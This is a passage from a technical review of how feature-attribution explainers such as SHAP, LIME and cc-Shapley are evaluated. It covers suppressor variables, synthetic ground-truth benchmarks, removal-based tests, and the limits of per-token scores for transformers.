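Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested the same idea on synthetic images. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 eight-by-eight-pixel images at each of five signal strengths. The class affected two patches on the left, one at the top and one at the bottom. A distractor unrelated to the class affected the top left patch and another at the top right. The top right pixels were suppressors because a model could use them to estimate the distractor and subtract it from the top left.

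Linear classifiers reached almost perfect accuracy at the highest signal strength. The researchers measured how often an explainer gave a class-related pixel a higher score than an unrelated one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect explainer would score 1. LIME and two permutation methods levelled off at around 0.6. SHAP, in a version that allows for correlated features, did moderately well. Pattern and three related methods came close to 1. The permutation methods even gave the top right patch, which had no class information, more importance than the highly informative bottom left patch.

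Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, turned to non-linear problems. They hid T-shaped and L-shaped figures in images of 64 by 64 pixels and tested sixteen explainers, mostly on neural networks. Smoothing the background noise creates suppressors by making neighbouring pixels correlated. It lowered the explainers' scores in most cases. With the smoothed background, a simple edge detector that ignores the model beat nearly all the explainers on two of the four tasks. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, credited the detector's success to the sharp outlines of the figures. The detector did not have the same success on brain scans with artificial lesions.

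Both benchmarks take the class-related pixels as the ground truth. A low score shows that an explainer also assigns importance to other pixels. It may still describe the model accurately, because the model may well depend on those pixels, as the best classifier in the linear experiment had to.

### Three purposes

Haufe and colleagues argue that giving credit to suppressors defeats the main purposes of attributions, the first of which is checking a model. A doctor who knows that a disease is unrelated to age might reject an excellent model because age has a high score. A doctor who knows less might trust the model and wrongly conclude that age affects the disease.

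Checks for discrimination can go wrong in the same way. Suppose that Y in Example B is an applicant's ability, X₂ is sex, coded −1 and 1, and X₁ is a test score that sex distorts. The model's output equals ability and is independent of sex, but sex still gets a non-zero attribution. We therefore can't tell from the attribution whether a model has a bias or corrects for one. An employer who reacted by deleting sex and relying on the test score would be using a score that has a correlation of −0.71 with sex.

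Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether explainers can reveal that a model has learned a shortcut. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a faint watermark. In the second, half of each had one, and in the third none did. The networks trained on the first version relied on the watermark. The chance that they scored a random dog as more dog-like than a random cat fell from 92% to 79% on test images where the watermark was no longer a clue.

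Five explainers nevertheless gave the watermarked area high importance for all three groups. The presence of a watermark in the test image accounted for more than 45% of the variation in that area's importance, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training accounted for at most 3%. Some importance is reasonable even for networks trained without watermarks, because their performance fell from 90% to 87% when half the test images had one. But the explainers barely distinguished the networks that relied on the watermark from those that did not, which is a failure even if an attribution is supposed to describe only the model.

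The second purpose is scientific discovery. In *cc-Shapley*, Martin and Haufe (2026) simulate patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise the reading, and the size of the breakfast is unrelated to diabetes. Patients who ate a lot get negative conditional Shapley values for carbohydrates, because a large breakfast can explain a high reading without diabetes. That is sound reasoning about a patient whose glucose level is known. But a researcher looking for causes of diabetes might conclude from the negative values that a large breakfast protects against the disease.

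The attributions of informative features can be affected too. In a second simulation, a high body mass index is associated with a higher risk of diabetes, but its Shapley values are negative because the model also includes two measures of blood sugar.

The third purpose is choosing what to change in the world. In Example B, changing a patient's blood pressure will not affect the disease, because the disease causes the blood pressure. A method can satisfy the statistical association property and still fail to identify what to change. Pattern satisfies it but assigns all the attribution to blood pressure, which is only a symptom. Sarpong and Commey, from outside Haufe's group, likewise warn that most attributions describe associations and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state.

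### What "using" a feature means

One reply is that the model in Example B does use x₂, and an explanation of the model should reflect that. If a clerk enters x₂ too high by 1, the output will be too high by 1. If we replace x₂ with its average for every patient, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1, which is no better than predicting 0 for everyone. A hospital with unreliable records of patients' ages would need to know about this dependence, and an attribution of zero would hide it.

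Haufe and colleagues answer that examples like this call into question what it means for a model to use a feature. The output of this model is statistically independent of X₂. They add that intervening on X₂ would not affect the output, which is true only if the intervention changes the patient herself and not just her record. If she were younger, her blood pressure would be lower too, and the two changes would cancel, but editing only the age in her record would change the output.

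At least five different questions are involved, and the two features get the same answer to only two of them.

| Question about Example B | Blood pressure (x₁) | Youth (x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Does editing this entry alone change the output? | Yes | Yes |
| Would changing it in the patient change the output? | Yes | No |
| Does the average output differ between patients with different values? | Yes | No |
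| Is it associated with the disease? | Yes | No |
| Would changing it in the patient change the disease? | No | No |

Interventional Shapley values address the first question, and the statistical association property addresses the fourth. The model can use youth even if youth is irrelevant to the disease, so people who make these two claims disagree only if one of them says that a single score answers both questions.

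Haufe and colleagues accept most of this, since they allow a different notion of correctness for each use. The April 2026 revision of their paper gives examples. A developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know which features the model uses. A regulator who finds that a hiring model uses a protected attribute also needs to know whether the model exploits the attribute or corrects for it. Haufe and colleagues say that no single current method serves the developer, the regulator, and a physician worried about features with no biological relevance.

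In their study of synthetic images, Wilming and colleagues also distinguish a feature's influence on the model from its relation to the outcome, and they grant that knowing the influence may be useful for debugging. They suggest highlighting only features that both influence the model and relate to the outcome. That would suit the doctor who wants to learn about the disease, but the hospital with unreliable age records would not learn that the model uses age.

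The remaining disagreement is partly about how readers interpret attributions. Wilming and colleagues believe that people typically assume a highlighted feature is related to the outcome, but they did not test this on users. If they are right, "false positive" is a fair name for credit given to a suppressor, since most readers will misunderstand that credit. Even so, a label stating that the score describes the model's response to its inputs might prevent the misunderstanding just as well as a new explainer would.

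### Repairing the attribution

The property also denies credit to some features that both sides would want to credit. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the outcome is their product. Together they determine the outcome, but each one alone is independent of it, so the property requires a score of zero for both. Similarly, in one of the *XAI-TRIS* tasks, the class depends on whether two figures have the same sign, so no single pixel is associated with it. Clark and colleagues still count the figures' pixels as important, under a broader definition that includes features related to the outcome "by construction".

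Martin and Haufe agree that looking at features one at a time is not enough. Their method, cc-Shapley, measures what we learn from observing a feature when the other features have been set by intervention. For the patient in Example B, observing average blood pressure on its own leaves the expected severity at 0. If we set her youth to 1 and observe the same blood pressure, the expected severity rises to 1. Blood pressure therefore gets 0.5, the average of these two changes, 0 and 1. Youth gets 0 because blood pressure is no longer evidence about the disease once we have set it ourselves, so there is nothing for age to correct.

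These scores sum to 0.5 although the prediction is 1, so cc-Shapley violates completeness. Introducing causes before their effects preserves completeness but violates symmetry. Youth then comes first and adds nothing to the conditional average, and blood pressure adds 1, which gives (1, 0). Martin and Haufe found that a version of this approach also handled the breakfast example well but was inconsistent when one variable affected another through a third. Both repairs require a causal diagram of the data, which usually has to come from expert knowledge.

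PatternLocal, a method from Gjølbye and colleagues, doesn't need a diagram. It starts with a linear approximation to the model near the input, such as LIME's, and replaces the weights with scores based on how each feature varies with the approximation's output in nearby training data. It did better than the other explainers on the non-linear *XAI-TRIS* tasks they report, but was no better than the edge detectors with moving figures and correlated noise. It needs enough training data close to each input.

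They deliberately use the approximation's output instead of the true outcome, because using the outcome would "explain the task, not the model". By that standard, cc-Shapley explains the task, because its scores are defined by the expected outcome rather than any particular model's output. A hospital with a faulty model would therefore get the same scores as a hospital with a perfect one.

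## Scoring explainers on models whose contributions are known

Other benchmarks take their ground truth from the model rather than from hidden signals in the data. Researchers write down a model whose contributions are clear from its formula, then check whether an explainer's attributions match them. Additive models look ideal for this. If the output is 3x₁ + x₂², few people would dispute that the first feature contributed 3x₁ and the second x₂².

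Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, tested five explainers in this way: SHAP, LIME, SHAPR, MAPLE and partial dependence. SHAPR is the conditional method of Aas and colleagues, named after its software package. MAPLE fits a linear model near the input and uses a random forest to decide which training rows count as near. Partial dependence fixes one feature at its value in the input and averages the model's output over the other features' values in the data.

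### Matching effects to features

Each test model is a sum of terms, which Carmichael and Scheirer call effects. An effect may involve one or more features, but these explainers return one number per feature, so an effect of two features has no direct counterpart in the explanation. MatchEffects therefore links each effect to the features it involves, groups all connected effects and features together, and compares the model's total for each group with the explainer's total.

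The model F = 3x₁ + x₂x₃ has two effects, 3x₁ and x₂x₃, which both equal 6 at the input (2, 2, 3). If the three features are independent and each average 1, the effects average 3 and 1 over the data. The interventional Shapley values are 3, 2 and 3, which sum to the difference between the output of 12 and the average output of 4. Because SHAP values are relative to the average, Carmichael and Scheirer add each group's average effect back before comparing them with the model's effects.

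| Group | Model's total | Shapley values | Average added back | Explainer's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 6 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 6 | 2 + 3 | 1 | 6 |

The error is zero. It would also be zero for the attributions (3, 5, 0) or (3, −95, 100), because the test uses only the total for x₂ and x₃. It therefore can't check how an explainer divides an interaction, which is where the sharing rules differ.

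If we add a term x₁x₂ to the model, all three features fall into one group, and any attribution that satisfies completeness gets a perfect score. Carmichael and Scheirer saw this danger and also report the average overlap between matched effects, which is 1 when every match is exact. Adding x₁x₂ lowers this average only from 0.75 to 0.6, even though the comparison then tests nothing except completeness.

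### Results on 2,000 formulas and four datasets

The synthetic models were 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features, built from operations such as products, ratios, logarithms and sines. Some had interactions of two or three features, and in some, up to 95% of the features had no effect on the output. SHAP did best, but every explainer's errors grew as the number of features and the number and order of interactions increased.

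SHAP explained 91% of the formulas, partial dependence 82%, MAPLE 80%, SHAPR 40% and LIME 39%. Some explainers failed because they tried inputs for which the formula was undefined, and others because they ran out of memory or exceeded a two-week time limit. LIME appeared to improve as features were added, because the larger models it could explain were the simple ones.

The real datasets covered Boston house prices, reoffending risk (COMPAS), home-equity credit (FICO) and shrunken images of handwritten digits (MNIST). For each of the first three, Carmichael and Scheirer trained both a generalised additive model, which adds up smooth curves, and a sum of small neural networks. The errors below are cosine distances, which are 0 when two lists of contributions are proportional, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

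| Model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, additive | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston, neural | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, additive | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, neural | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, additive | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, neural | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | – |
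| MNIST, neural | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

Carmichael and Scheirer conclude that SHAP is the best of the five explainers but that all of them eventually fail. They add that an explainer that does poorly on additive models should not be trusted on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions. They also find that an explainer can get the individual contributions wrong even when its numbers add up to roughly the right prediction.

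### Why SHAP's error is almost zero

SHAP's lead looks overwhelming, but most of it follows from the definitions. Suppose the model is a sum of single-feature functions, F(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). The interventional value function is then:

v(S) = Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) over known features + Σ E[fⱼ(Xⱼ)] over absent features

Making feature i known replaces E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)] with fᵢ(xᵢ) and changes nothing else. It therefore adds the same amount to every set S, and the average over all orders is that amount:

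φᵢ = fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

Adding the mean back gives fᵢ(xᵢ), which is the ground truth. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove a more general version that holds no matter how strongly the features depend on one another. They also ran the standard SHAP software on an additive model of travel-to-work data, and the SHAP scores for one feature fell almost exactly on that feature's curve in the model.

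So an error of 0.001 shows that the software computed interventional Shapley values accurately. It isn't evidence that these values are the right target, because the benchmark's ground truth is the same quantity plus a constant. It also gives no reason to prefer the Shapley rule to other sharing rules, because when a feature adds the same amount to every set, leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value give that amount too.

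Interactions do not change this much. Every effect that touches a group's features belongs to the group, so linearity and the dummy axiom guarantee that the group's interventional Shapley values sum to its total minus its average. Exact values would therefore score zero error on all 2,000 formulas, and SHAP's growing error on the harder ones must come from the computation, which used 100 cluster centres as background data and sampled the subsets. Carmichael and Scheirer show one formula, x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁, for which SHAP is badly wrong when a feature is close to zero. All the effects in that formula fall into one group, so completeness should have made the total exact, and the error came from the implementation rather than from how Shapley values divide credit.

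### Constants and coefficients

The other explainers score poorly partly because of how their outputs are compared with the true contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average effects back for SHAP and SHAPR, but they describe no such step for LIME, MAPLE or partial dependence. Consider the model (x₁ + 5) + (x₂ − 5), where both features average 0. At (1, 1) its formula gives contributions of 6 and −4. The Shapley values are 1 and 1, and adding back the average effects of 5 and −5 gives the correct contributions. LIME multiplies each slope by the feature's value and also gets 1 and 1, which has a cosine distance of 0.80 from the true contributions. But the model x₁ + x₂ has the same outputs, so no explainer that uses only inputs and outputs could recover the 6 and −4.

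Partial dependence is the explainer most obviously penalized for a constant offset. For an additive model without interactions, subtracting the model's average output from a feature's partial dependence gives exactly its interventional Shapley value. Yet on the additive Boston model, partial dependence had an error of 0.340 and SHAP had an error of 0.001. In the published plots, some of the explainers' curves have the right shape but sit too high or too low, which is consistent with an offset. It is unclear how much of each error comes from such offsets.

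LIME also measures something different from the contribution in the formula. If an effect is x₂² and x₂ is 1, a line fitted close to that point has a slope of 2, so slope times value is 2, while the formula's contribution is 1. The slope correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in x₂.

Carmichael and Scheirer did correct a worse mistake in two 2020 benchmarks, one by Crabbé and colleagues and one by Lakkaraju and colleagues, that treated linear regression coefficients as the true contributions. In the model 3x₁, if x₁ averages 4 and its value in the input is 6, the coefficient is 3, the coefficient times the value is 18, and the Shapley value is 3 × (6 − 4) = 6. A benchmark that uses 3 as the true contribution will mark a perfect SHAP explanation as wrong.

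### Did SHAPR fail?

Carmichael and Scheirer were surprised that SHAPR, an extension of SHAP meant to handle dependent features, did worse than the original. On real data, though, it was aiming at something else. Bordt and von Luxburg work out the conditional Shapley values for the model x₁ + x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ:

φ₁ = (1 + ρ/2)x₁ − (ρ/2)x₂ and φ₂ = (1 + ρ/2)x₂ − (ρ/2)x₁

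With a correlation of 0.8, the conditional values at (1, 0) are 1.4 and −0.4, whereas the formula's contributions are 1 and 0. An exact conditional explainer would therefore have a cosine distance of 0.04 from the benchmark's ground truth. For the model that ignores its second feature, the conditional values are 0.6 and 0.4, which are a distance of 0.17 from the formula's contributions of 1 and 0. SHAPR's error on the additive Boston model was 0.111, so the difference between conditional values and the formula's contributions could in principle account for all of it.

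The same formula casts doubt on one of the more alarming examples. The neural model trained on the Boston data predicted house prices using a feature derived from the share of Black residents in each town. SHAP tracked the feature's effect closely, while SHAPR's scores were widely scattered around the true curve. Carmichael and Scheirer call this a high-variance estimate and count it among failures that could do damage in a deployed model. But a feature's conditional value also depends on the other features, so two towns with the same share of Black residents should get different scores, and some scatter would remain even if SHAPR made no errors. An auditor who wants to see how the model's predictions change with race should still use the interventional scores.

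The synthetic formulas give a cleaner test because Carmichael and Scheirer drew every feature independently. The two value functions then agree, so SHAPR and SHAP have the same target. SHAPR still did considerably worse when there were interactions. It explained fewer than half as many models as SHAP, so the two were scored on different sets. But SHAPR probably ran out of time and memory on the largest models, and leaving those out should have made its task easier. It therefore appears to have estimated its own target poorly on the synthetic formulas. On the real data, the published errors combine poor estimation with a difference in target. Separating the two would require the true conditional values, which, as Chen and colleagues point out, are unknown except in very simple cases such as synthetic normal data.

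In *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021) generated data from known distributions, calculated conditional Shapley values from them, and measured how closely each explainer's attributions correlated with those values. For a neural network trained on features with a correlation of 0.5, SHAPR scored 0.930, SHAP 0.810 and LIME 0.711. On data simulated to resemble wine measurements, SHAPR scored 0.945 and SHAP 0.825.

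SHAPR thus scores best when the ground truth is conditional, and SHAP when it is a term in the formula. The earlier simulations by Aas and colleagues and by Janzing and colleagues gave opposite results for the same reason. Liu and colleagues are open about their choice of ground truth. Their software offers an interventional version of every measure, which they recommend for explaining why a model denied a loan.

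### Dividing an interaction

An additive formula with interactions is also not a unique ground truth, because the same function can be written with different effects. The product x₂x₃, for example, equals (x₂ − 1)(x₃ − 1) + x₂ + x₃ − 1, which has two single-feature effects that the original lacks. This doesn't affect MatchEffects, which adds up everything in a group, but a benchmark that checked how the total is divided within the group would have to choose one of the formulas.

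Bordt and von Luxburg show that value functions meeting a mild condition correspond one-to-one with ways of writing the model as a sum of effects, so choosing a value function amounts to choosing one of these sums. The effects are the dividends described earlier, and the Shapley value divides each one equally among the features involved.

In the worked example, the interventional value function splits x₂x₃ at (2, 3) into a constant of 1, an effect of 1 for x₂, an effect of 2 for x₃ and a joint effect of 2. Dividing the joint effect equally between the two features gives Shapley values of 2 for x₂ and 3 for x₃. A reader cannot tell from these scores that there was a joint effect, and a feature with several joint effects of opposite signs can get a score of zero.

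Bordt and von Luxburg's remedy is to report joint effects separately, for groups of up to a chosen number n of features. These n-Shapley values recover any additive model whose interactions involve at most n features, if the value function is interventional or the features are independent. However, they are harder to estimate. On a many-dimensional checkerboard function, Bordt and von Luxburg could measure a three-way interaction precisely and detect a seven-way interaction reliably, but measuring the seven-way interaction would have taken too many samples.

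### A benchmark that removes one part at a time

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, do not need an additive model. They define the true importance of a part of the input as the model's output minus its output after an intervention on that part:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

This is leave-one-out. The approach comes from FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds with interchangeable beaks, eyes, feet, tails, wings and bodies. Its creators included birds with missing parts in the training data, so that a bird without wings would not be a strange input for the model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to three other kinds of data:

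- For black-and-white images, they reduced the birds to silhouettes, which left 47 of the original 50 species distinguishable.
- For time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from the centre, giving up to 1,251 time steps.
- For tabular data, they trained a network on three features with 100 steps each. The label depends on whether a weighted sum of sines exceeds 0.6. Here the intervention lowers one feature by a single step.

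They tested nine explainers: LIME, SHAP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient, RISE (which hides random regions), LORE (which learns rules near the input) and two versions of T-SHAP (which applies Shapley values to stretches of a time series). They did not test every explainer on every kind of data. The table gives each explainer's similarity score, which is 1 if the explainer spreads importance exactly as the ground truth does.

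| Explainer | Silhouettes | Time series | Tabular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | – | 0.636 |
| SHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |
| LORE | – | – | 0.784 |
| T-SHAP, two versions | – | 0.386 and 0.424 | – |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current explainers have serious limitations and that different families suit different kinds of data. The tabular results have a simpler explanation. Lowering a feature by one hundredth of its range and recording the change in output is almost the same as computing a gradient, so the plain gradient scores 0.980. SHAP scored 0.001 on the additive models for much the same reason.

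The other explainers measure the effect of much larger changes. For example, suppose the first feature is at its maximum of 1 and the second is at 0.5, with weights of 0.5 and 0.25 in the weighted sum of sines before the threshold. Setting each feature to zero lowers the sum by 0.50 and 0.18 respectively. Lowering each by one step lowers the sum by 0.0001 and 0.0028, because the first sine curve is flat at its peak. The two changes rank the features in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values do not depend on the model's behaviour immediately around the input, so there is no reason to expect them to match the effect of a one-step change. Sampling error is also unlikely to explain SHAP's 0.601, since three features have only eight subsets.

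The silhouettes are a truer case of removal, but the target is still leave-one-out. In the earlier example of taking the largest of three inputs, (5, 4, 0), the leave-one-out scores are (1, 0, 0). The Shapley values of 3, 2 and 0, scaled to sum to 1, have a similarity of 0.6 to those scores, while Integrated Gradients gets 1. Exact Shapley values would therefore score lower whenever one part of a bird can replace another.

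Scores on the silhouettes also varied far more between images than between explainers, with standard deviations above 0.4 for the top three explainers. LIME came last on similarity but first on the other two measures that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used, one of which favours LIME because it ignores the background. SHAP's score of 0.007 on the time series is the clearest sign of a real failure. SHAP treated each time step as a separate feature, so it had to estimate over a thousand numbers, and no plausible change of target would explain so poor a score.

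### Tests without a known answer

For most models nobody knows the contributions, so researchers test whether an attribution predicts how the output changes when they alter the input. The deletion test replaces features with filler one at a time, from highest-ranked to lowest, and records the output at each step. A good ranking makes the output fall quickly. The insertion test starts with an input that is all filler and restores the highest-ranked features first, so a good ranking makes the output rise quickly. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) notes that inserting the most important features first is the same as deleting the least important first and reading the curve backwards.

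Each point on these curves is a value of v(S), and the filler is the rule for absent features. The tests use only the ranking of the features, so the attributions (3, 2, 0) and (5, 1, 0) get the same score.

A test can also favour explainers that use the same filler as it does, as *Explaining by Removing* demonstrates on handwritten digits. When the test replaced missing pixels with zeros, the explainer that also used zeros scored best. When the test used a second model trained to imitate the first with pixels missing, the explainer based on that second model scored best.

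In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tried 11 fillers on more than 15 explainers for an image classifier, and the deletion ranking changed substantially with the filler. They prove this can happen even with a linear model. If the filler is zero, removing a feature changes the output by its weight times its value, and the best explainers include Integrated Gradients and RISE. If the filler is random noise added to the feature, the change depends on the weight alone, and the best explainers are based on the plain gradient. For 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 10), the second feature matters more with zeros, but the first matters more with noise.

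Insertion rankings were much steadier, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. About 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike anything in the training data, so the test mostly measured how the classifier handles strange inputs. They want a filler that removes information but still leaves a normal-looking image, and no existing filler did both well. They propose generating a separate filler image for each model, designed to produce no activity in the model's last hidden layer. This balanced the two goals better.

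They reject one natural solution, which is to let a generative model fill the gap from the rest of the picture. If a classifier recognises a husky by the snow around it, the generative model would replace deleted snow with more snow, and deleting the most important region would change nothing. This is conditional removal, in which the remaining features partly restore the missing one. Whether that is a defect depends, as before, on whether the user wants to know which features the classifier uses or which features predict its output.

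*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) compared four variants of Integrated Gradients. When the test replaced removed pixels with a fixed value, plain Integrated Gradients ranked first if the most relevant pixels were removed first, but second if the order was reversed. Estimating each removed pixel from its neighbours, with some noise, gave the same ranking in both orders. This makes the test more consistent, but two tests that fill in pixels the same way can agree and still favour explainers that also fill them in that way.

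*AttributionLab* (2023) compared insertion and deletion scores with the known answer for a specially designed network and found that they agreed closely. The images consisted of ones and zeros, and removing a zero changed nothing, so everyone could agree that zero meant an absent pixel. Photographs and loan applications have no such obvious value to stand in for a missing feature.

Retraining is another way to avoid strange inputs. In ROAR (remove and retrain), researchers delete the top-ranked features from all the data, train a new model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. But the new model can recover the deleted information from correlated features, and it is not the model the attributions described. On the simulated wine data, Liu and colleagues found that SHAPR came closest to the conditional Shapley values but had the lowest ROAR score, 0.549, compared with 0.698 for random numbers.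 They recommend following such tests with studies on people.

Infidelity uses the attributions themselves and not just their ranking. Sarpong and Commey give the formula:

infidelity = E[(I · φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change to the input, and I · φ, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its score, is the change in output that the attribution predicts. The best possible φ is a kind of gradient averaged over the neighbourhood, and it depends on how the tester draws I. For a linear model, it is the list of coefficients. Infidelity therefore uses the ground truth that Carmichael and Scheirer had rejected, and in this form it penalises a correct Shapley value of 6 for 3x₁ because the coefficient is 3.

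### One test, two rankings

A small example shows how heavily a test's result can depend on the rule for removing features. The model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, the two features have a correlation of 0.8, and the input is (1, 1). The interventional Shapley values are (1, 0) and the conditional ones are (0.6, 0.4). The test removes each feature in turn, compares the drop in output with the feature's score, and adds up the squared differences.

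With interventional removal, taking away x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and taking away x₂ changes nothing. With conditional removal, x₂ still suggests that x₁ is about 0.8, so taking away x₁ lowers the output by only 0.2.

| Removal rule | Drops in output | Error of (1, 0) | Error of (0.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |
| Conditional | 0.2 and 0 | 0.64 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

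Among attributions that sum to 1, the interventional values have the smallest error under interventional removal, and the conditional values have the smallest error under conditional removal. Without that requirement, leave-one-out would have zero error under either rule, with (1, 0) for interventional removal and (0.2, 0) for conditional removal, because the test leaves out one feature at a time.

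## Transformers and the limits of one score per word

The additive models used as benchmarks may have little in common with language models, nearly all of which are transformers. In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) argue that a transformer cannot represent an additive function of its input words. They conclude that this casts doubt on SHAP, LIME and every other explainer that gives each word a single score.

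### Averages instead of sums

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each as a list of numbers. To update a token's list, the attention mechanism scores how relevant every token in the text is to that token, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average of the tokens' lists. Further layers process the result.

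The proof depends on the attention weights always summing to 1. If a review is the word "perfect" repeated k times, all the copies have the same numbers and relevance, so each gets an attention weight of 1/k and their average is the same for any k. The later layers therefore receive the same input and return the same output. An additive model would instead add its weight for "perfect" again with each repetition. Leemann and colleagues extend the argument to transformers with many layers, and to additive models in which a word's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are models with a constant output and models that depend only on the first word.

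They give an example from BERT, a transformer often used to classify text. A four-layer version gave these scores, which are the log-odds that a review is positive:

| Review | Score |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

If BERT were additive, the first two rows would mean that "perfect" adds nothing in second place, so "worst perfect" would score the same as "worst", −2.6. BERT gives it 0.0, which is much closer to −0.05, the average of 2.5 and −2.6.

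### What the proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the transformer has no information about word positions, that the special start token BERT places before every text counts as an ordinary word, and that the additive formula must hold for texts of every length up to the maximum.

A start token can supply the missing word count. Suppose it contributes 0 to the average, "perfect" contributes 1.5, and all tokens get equal attention. With one "perfect", the average is 0.75 and the start token's share of attention is 1/2. With two, the average is 1 and the share is 1/3. Dividing the average by the share gives 1.5 and 3, the correct sums. The same division works for any mixture of words. A large enough feed-forward layer can perform it because texts have a maximum length.

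Research on counting supports both the proof and this exception. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that a transformer without positional information or limits on which tokens can attend to which others cannot distinguish "10" from "1100", because both strings are half ones and half zeros. But *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) describes a transformer that computes one divided by a word's count and then inverts the result. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) reports a trained model in which attention on the start token became a proxy for the count.

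Leemann and colleagues accept that positional information could in theory distinguish texts of different lengths. They argue that the later layers would have to undo the averaging for an extremely large number of possible texts, which no realistic network could do. But in the start-token construction, those layers need only two numbers, the average and the start token's share.

The third assumption matters for explainers that never change the length of the text. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting tokens can produce unusual inputs, so many implementations replace them with a filler token. Every version of the text then has the same number of tokens, so an average over them is a sum divided by a constant, and the proof doesn't rule out an additive model.

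The experiments used complete transformers, with positional information and, for BERT, a start token. Leemann and colleagues generated sentences from ten words with fixed weights, including 1.5 for "perfect", and drew positive or negative labels from the resulting log-odds. After training, a plain feed-forward network gave steadily higher scores the more times "perfect" appeared, but BERT, the smaller DistilBERT, and GPT-2 gave almost constant scores, however many layers they had.

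These results show what the transformers learned, not what they could represent. The test inputs were also very unusual, since the training sentences averaged 15 words and only one word in twenty was "perfect". Additive models may do better on ordinary sentences. A linear model fitted to the outputs of a two-layer BERT had a mean squared error of 0.28, which is small compared with the variance of about 5.6 in the true log-odds of such sentences, although BERT's own scores may vary less.

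### SLALOM's two scores

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token a value and an importance. Their Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model, or SLALOM, imitates a transformer with a weighted average:

F(t) = Σ αᵢ × value(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(importance(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(importance(tⱼ))

Here t is the text, tᵢ is its i-th token and F(t) is the log-odds. A token's value is the output it would produce alone. Its importance determines how much weight that value gets when other tokens are present. Only differences in importance affect the output, so the importances are made to sum to a fixed total.

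Suppose "the" has value 1 and "perfect" has value 2.5, and the exponentials of their importances are 1 and 4. "The perfect" then scores (1 × 1 + 4 × 2.5) / 5 = 2.2. "The" scores 1 by itself, but adding it to "perfect" lowers the score by 0.3, so no single additive score for "the" can match both effects.

We can recover these numbers by querying the model. Its score for a single word is that word's value. The score for the pair is 80% of the way from 1 to 2.5, so "perfect" has 80% of the weight. For n different tokens, 2n − 1 queries are enough, but using so few is numerically unstable. Leemann and colleagues instead use thousands of queries and two fitting methods. The fast method fits the values and importances using random pairs of words from the text. The high-fidelity method deletes up to five tokens from the original text, then alternates between fitting the values and fitting the importances.

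SLALOM estimates importance from the model's outputs, not its attention weights. This avoids the problem Sarpong and Commey describe, that very different attention weights can produce nearly identical predictions.

Leemann and colleagues used each explanation to predict how a model's output would change when up to ten words were removed from a film review. High-fidelity SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network. The fast version of SLALOM took 2.0 seconds per explanation with 5,000 samples, compared with 11.6 seconds for SHAP.

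But imitating the model more closely did not produce better rankings. In deletion tests, where higher scores are better, high-fidelity SLALOM scored about the same as SHAP on film reviews (0.866 and 0.868) and lower on restaurant reviews (0.687 and 0.854). The fast version of SLALOM also scored higher than SHAP (0.960 and 0.802) on a feed-forward network with no attention, so success in these tests doesn't show that SLALOM has captured the effect of attention.

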